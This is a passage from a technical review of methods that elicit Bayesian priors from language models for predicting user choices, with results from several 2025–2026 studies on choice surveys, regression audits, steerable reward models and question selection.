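AutoElicit also takes priors from a language model, combining answers to 100 differently worded prompts. It did significantly worse than the new method on London trips, electric cars and beer, and the other differences between the two in the table were not significant. Without user descriptions, AutoElicit did significantly better on Swissmetro. The comparison is a little unfair to AutoElicit, which was designed for regression. Its prompts don't cover a general preference for one kind of option, such as cars over buses, which probably matters a lot for London trips.

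The comparison with direct prediction is more informative about the model, because both columns use the same model with the same information. On London trips, direct prediction was 18 points behind before the model had anything to update on, so slow updating can't explain that gap. Either the model predicts from a different prior than the one it states, or it has trouble working out which option a given set of tastes favours, as Gemma 2 9B did with flights.

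Updating was also a problem on some data sets. As the number of observed choices grew, direct prediction fell further behind the Bayesian program on Swissmetro, beer and both car surveys, by up to 17 points. On the other three data sets, it improved about as fast as the Bayesian program. So both faults occur, and their relative size depends on the task. Having the model restate the traveller's tastes after every choice would separate the two faults better, and a model that reasons in writing might reduce both.

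*Agentic-Priors* also tests which part of the stated prior is weak by replacing parts of it with those from hierarchical Bayes. Before any choices, giving the language model's prior the covariance from hierarchical Bayes changed accuracy by at most 2 points, so the remaining gap comes from the mean. After eleven credit-card choices, the same replacement raised accuracy from 70.9% to 77.5%, close to the 77.9% of hierarchical Bayes. This matches the normal model, in which a wrong mean reduces accuracy most at the start and a wrong spread slows learning later. A fixed standard deviation also omits correlations between tastes.

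To measure how useful such a prior is, the researchers fitted hierarchical Bayes to surveys of different sizes and compared it with the language model. Hierarchical Bayes needed between 6 and 38 surveyed users to overtake the language model on log loss. On accuracy, it needed about six at most, except for beer, where it needed about 65. A company with even a small survey of its own customers therefore gains little from asking a language model.

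Most of the value came from the model's knowledge of the task. Descriptions of the users raised accuracy by 15 points for London trips and by 7 or 8 for Swissmetro and beer. For credit cards, the descriptions contained only age, gender and income, and they lowered accuracy by a significant 3 points. Hierarchical Bayes gained less than half a point from the same facts, so they were nearly useless for predicting choices, and adjusting its prior to them made the model less accurate.

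### When a stated prior helps

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested the same idea in regression with as few as 20 data points. The priors were guesses by Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about how strongly each feature affects an outcome, such as the price of a house. The methods used for comparison shrink every effect toward zero, and the amount of shrinkage depends mostly on the data.

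A prior helps if the variance it removes exceeds the squared bias it adds. By the earlier formula for the error of a shrunken estimate, a prior with variance $t^2$ and a mean that is off by δ still helps after $n$ readings with noise variance $s^2$ as long as

$$n\,(\delta^2-2t^2)\le s^2.$$

With the usual $s^2=1$ and $t^2=0.25$, a prior helps at every $n$ if its mean is off by less than 0.71. If the mean is off by 0.8, the prior helps for the first seven choices and then hurts slightly. If the mean is off by 1.4, the prior hurts from the first choice. The same error does more harm when the prior is narrower. With $t^2=0.05$, a prior whose mean is off by only 0.5 hurts from the seventh choice on.

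The audit's results were mixed. The clearest gain came from 1,434 New York house sales in May and June 2026, too recent for the models to have memorised. With 20 sales, Gemini's prior gave a typical error 5.8% lower than the best rival's. The gain shrank to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100. On 18 further problems, selected by a rule fixed in advance, the prior clearly helped on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and hurt on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were artificial data sets whose descriptions had nothing to do with how the data were generated, so 57% overstates the risk in ordinary use.

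Part of the problem is that the models tend to report how a feature correlates with the outcome on its own, while a regression coefficient measures its effect with the other features held fixed. Large houses have more bedrooms and sell for more, but an extra bedroom in a house of the same size may add little to the price. Changing the prompt did not fix this. On three problems from physics and economics, Gemini got the sign of every relevant effect right and gave irrelevant features no effect, but it got the magnitudes wrong.

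The models' stated uncertainty was unreliable too. Their 95% intervals contained from 10% to 100% of the true effects. Estimating the spread around the model's guesses from the data reduced the harm from a bad guess about fourfold in one test. Another safeguard mixes the model's prior with a vague one and shifts weight to whichever predicts the data better. Its error stayed within 7.5% of the best available choice on all the additional problems. A simpler rule, which either keeps the model's prior or discards it, was up to 13.9% worse than the best choice because it kept some harmful priors.

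### Asking sixteen times

Zou and Liu prove that asking a language model for the same guess repeatedly and combining the answers can produce a confident but wrong estimate if the answers share a bias. Suppose answer $k$ equals the true value $\theta$ plus a shared nonzero bias $b$ plus independent noise of variance $v$. A program that treats $K$ answers as independent evidence multiplies their distributions together. As $K$ grows, its estimate approaches $\theta+b$ and the variance it computes, $v/K$, approaches zero, so its interval almost never contains $\theta$.

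In the earlier example, the traveller's four choices average −0.6, and the population's mean taste for cheap, quick flights is 0.8. A language model gives 1.3 every time, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Answers combined as independent | Prior standard deviation | 95% interval | Estimate after four choices | Choices needed for a negative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 to 2.28 | 0.35 | 9 |
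| 4 | 0.25 | 0.81 to 1.79 | 0.92 | 35 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 1.06 to 1.54 | 1.19 | 139 |

The correct estimate is 0.10. Repetition has added no information, yet it turns a modest error in the prior mean into severe over-shrinkage.

In the audit, errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and models from different companies. If the errors of $K$ answers all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, the average of those answers is only as precise as the average of $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent answers. For 20 answers and a correlation of 0.93, that is 1.07 independent answers. Zou and Liu found that averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. A developer can average the answers' means and keep the prior at least as wide as a typical single answer, which is roughly what AutoElicit does. This avoids false confidence but does not improve the guess.

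### A reward model with a Beta prior

A designer can also build the weighting into a network. The reward models used in post-training normally apply one standard to everybody. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains one that takes $N$ examples of which answer somebody preferred, along with a new pair of answers. For the new pair, it outputs a probability μ that the first answer is better and a confidence τ, which together define a Beta distribution. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises distance from a uniform Beta(1,1) prior. The penalty has strength $\lambda/N$, so it weakens as examples accumulate.

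The penalty's effect can be worked out exactly. If people who gave such examples prefer the first answer with probability $p$, the loss is lowest at

$$\mu=B\cdot\tfrac12+(1-B)\,p,\qquad B=\frac{2\lambda}{N+2\lambda}.$$

With the λ of 0.1 that Hong and colleagues used, $B$ is 0.17 for one example and 0.01 for sixteen. This shrinks the prediction toward even odds but never changes which answer the model favours. The expectations that affect the ranking are part of $p$, which the network learns from its training data. So the Beta prior reduces the model's confidence, but it isn't a prior over what users want, and nobody estimated its strength from how much users differ.

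| Accuracy | 1 example | 2 examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | Fixed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer answer preferred | 68.9% | 83.4% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| More harmful answer preferred | 54.8% | 79.6% | 86.9% | 88.4% | 12.8% |
| General benchmark (RM-Bench) | 60.5% | 64.9% | 67.6% | 69.1% | 70.2% |

Two examples were enough to reverse the model's standard on most pairs, making it far more steerable than the language models in the flipped-label tests. This steerability comes with a weak default. With few examples, the model did worse than a fixed reward model, and it never caught up on the general benchmark. It also adopts users' preferences for harmful answers, so Hong and colleagues recommend separate safeguards. The examples and test pairs came from the same data set, so the experiment tested how well the model adapts to a shared standard. It doesn't show how well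 the model would learn one person's taste.

### Choosing what to ask

So far the evidence has been whatever the user happened to choose. A system with explicit beliefs can also work out which question would teach it most. The expected information gain of a question $q$ with possible answers $y$ is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H\bigl[p(y\mid q)\bigr]-E_\theta\,H\bigl[p(y\mid\theta,q)\bigr],$$

where θ is what the user wants and $H$ is entropy. The first term is high if the system can't guess the answer. The second subtracts the part of that uncertainty that would remain even if it knew what the user wanted.

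Suppose the traveller with two afternoon bookings is equally likely to be loyal to the airline or to dislike mornings. A loyal traveller says yes to "Do you collect this airline's miles?" 90% of the time, and the other kind 10% of the time. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit, 0.47 of which would remain if the system knew the reason for the bookings, so the question is expected to give 0.53 bits of information about that reason. If both kinds of traveller split evenly on "Window or aisle?", that answer also has an entropy of 1 bit but gives no information about the reason. A method that scores questions only by the entropy of their answers would rate the two equally. Expected information differs from the value-of-information rule of Dong and colleagues, which counts an answer only if it would improve the recommendation.

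*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to language models. At each turn, the model lists possible values of θ, and a filter discards those that make an earlier answer too improbable. The model then proposes questions, and the program asks the one with the highest expected gain. The table shows how often GPT-4o won 20 Questions with this method and with parts of it replaced.

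| GPT-4o, games won | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply asks questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| No second term in the formula | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Model picks from the proposed questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| No filter on the model's beliefs | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Removing the filter hurt performance most for animals and things. The model kept proposing candidates that contradicted earlier answers, so careful calculation based on them did worse than no calculation. This agrees with the comparison between explicit updating and direct prediction. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged and do part of the inference outside the model, whereas Bayesian teaching trains the model itself to update better.

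The filter gives equal probability to every candidate it keeps, whether that candidate describes a common want or a very rare one, so the prior affects only which candidates the model proposes. Choudhury and colleagues chose equal weights because the model's own probabilities were concentrated on a few candidates, another sign that its distribution is too narrow.

### Wants outside the list of features

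An explicit prior covers only the tastes its designer listed. Suppose the traveller books slow, expensive flights to collect miles, but the list has only price and duration. The program can treat these bookings only as noise or as evidence of weak or reversed tastes for cheap, quick flights. As such bookings accumulate, it assigns more probability to the wrong explanation and may recommend slow, expensive flights with any airline. A better prior over the listed tastes would not fix this, and neither would more choices of the same kind.

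In a second experiment, Choudhury and colleagues let θ be a paragraph about a user's taste in films instead of an item from a fixed list. The system asked each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films, which a language model playing the user rated. Choosing questions by expected information led to better-rated recommendations than letting the model ask freely, though free questioning was more competitive here than in 20 Questions. A paragraph can include details such as airline miles or a dislike of sad endings, but the system can only consider paragraphs that the model generates. Language models also generated the simulated users' answers, so real users' tastes may differ more from those paragraphs.

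### Users unlike those behind the prior

The same prior can also improve predictions for one population and not another. The two car surveys used the same questions in the United States and China. The language model's prior improved log loss for American buyers, from 1.101 to 0.989, and worsened it for Chinese buyers, from 1.100 to 1.150, although the second change wasn't significant. Hierarchical Bayes was also less accurate for the Chinese buyers, so the model's knowledge explains only part of the difference.

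One response is to replace the initial prior as users arrive. *Agentic-Priors* lists *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors* (2026) among the methods that learn shared preferences from earlier users before adapting to a new one. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) tested a system that starts with no data. A tutor that can answer in six styles shows each student two answers to each of 24 questions and observes which one the student picks. After each student leaves, the system refits a prior to all the students so far. After $n$ students, it reserves a probability of at least 20/(20 + $n$) for students unlike any it has seen, which is about 5% after 350 students.

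The researchers measured how much of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs of styles each method removed, on three groups of simulated students.

| Avoidable loss removed | Eight distinct profiles | Mixed traits | Mixed traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning each student alone | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Shrinking toward one population mean | 23% | 37% | 38% |
| Prior that also learns how students differ | 48% | 44% | 46% |

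For the eight distinct profiles, shrinking every student's estimate toward one mean was worse than ignoring the other students. The spread of the prior mattered more than its exact shape. On the students used for development, a single normal distribution with a learned covariance did as well as a mixture of several, while a prior with a single narrow type raised the loss by 16%.

The system also has a gate that turns off the population prior unless it has predicted earlier students' choices better than learning about each student separately. In a simulated population whose members had nothing in common, using the prior without the gate raised the loss by 13%, while with the gate the loss stayed within 1% of that from learning separately. But the gate depends on the average over past users, so if the prior helps most of them, it stays on for an unusual user too. That user's only protection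 is the small probability that Puech and colleagues reserved for people the system has never seen.
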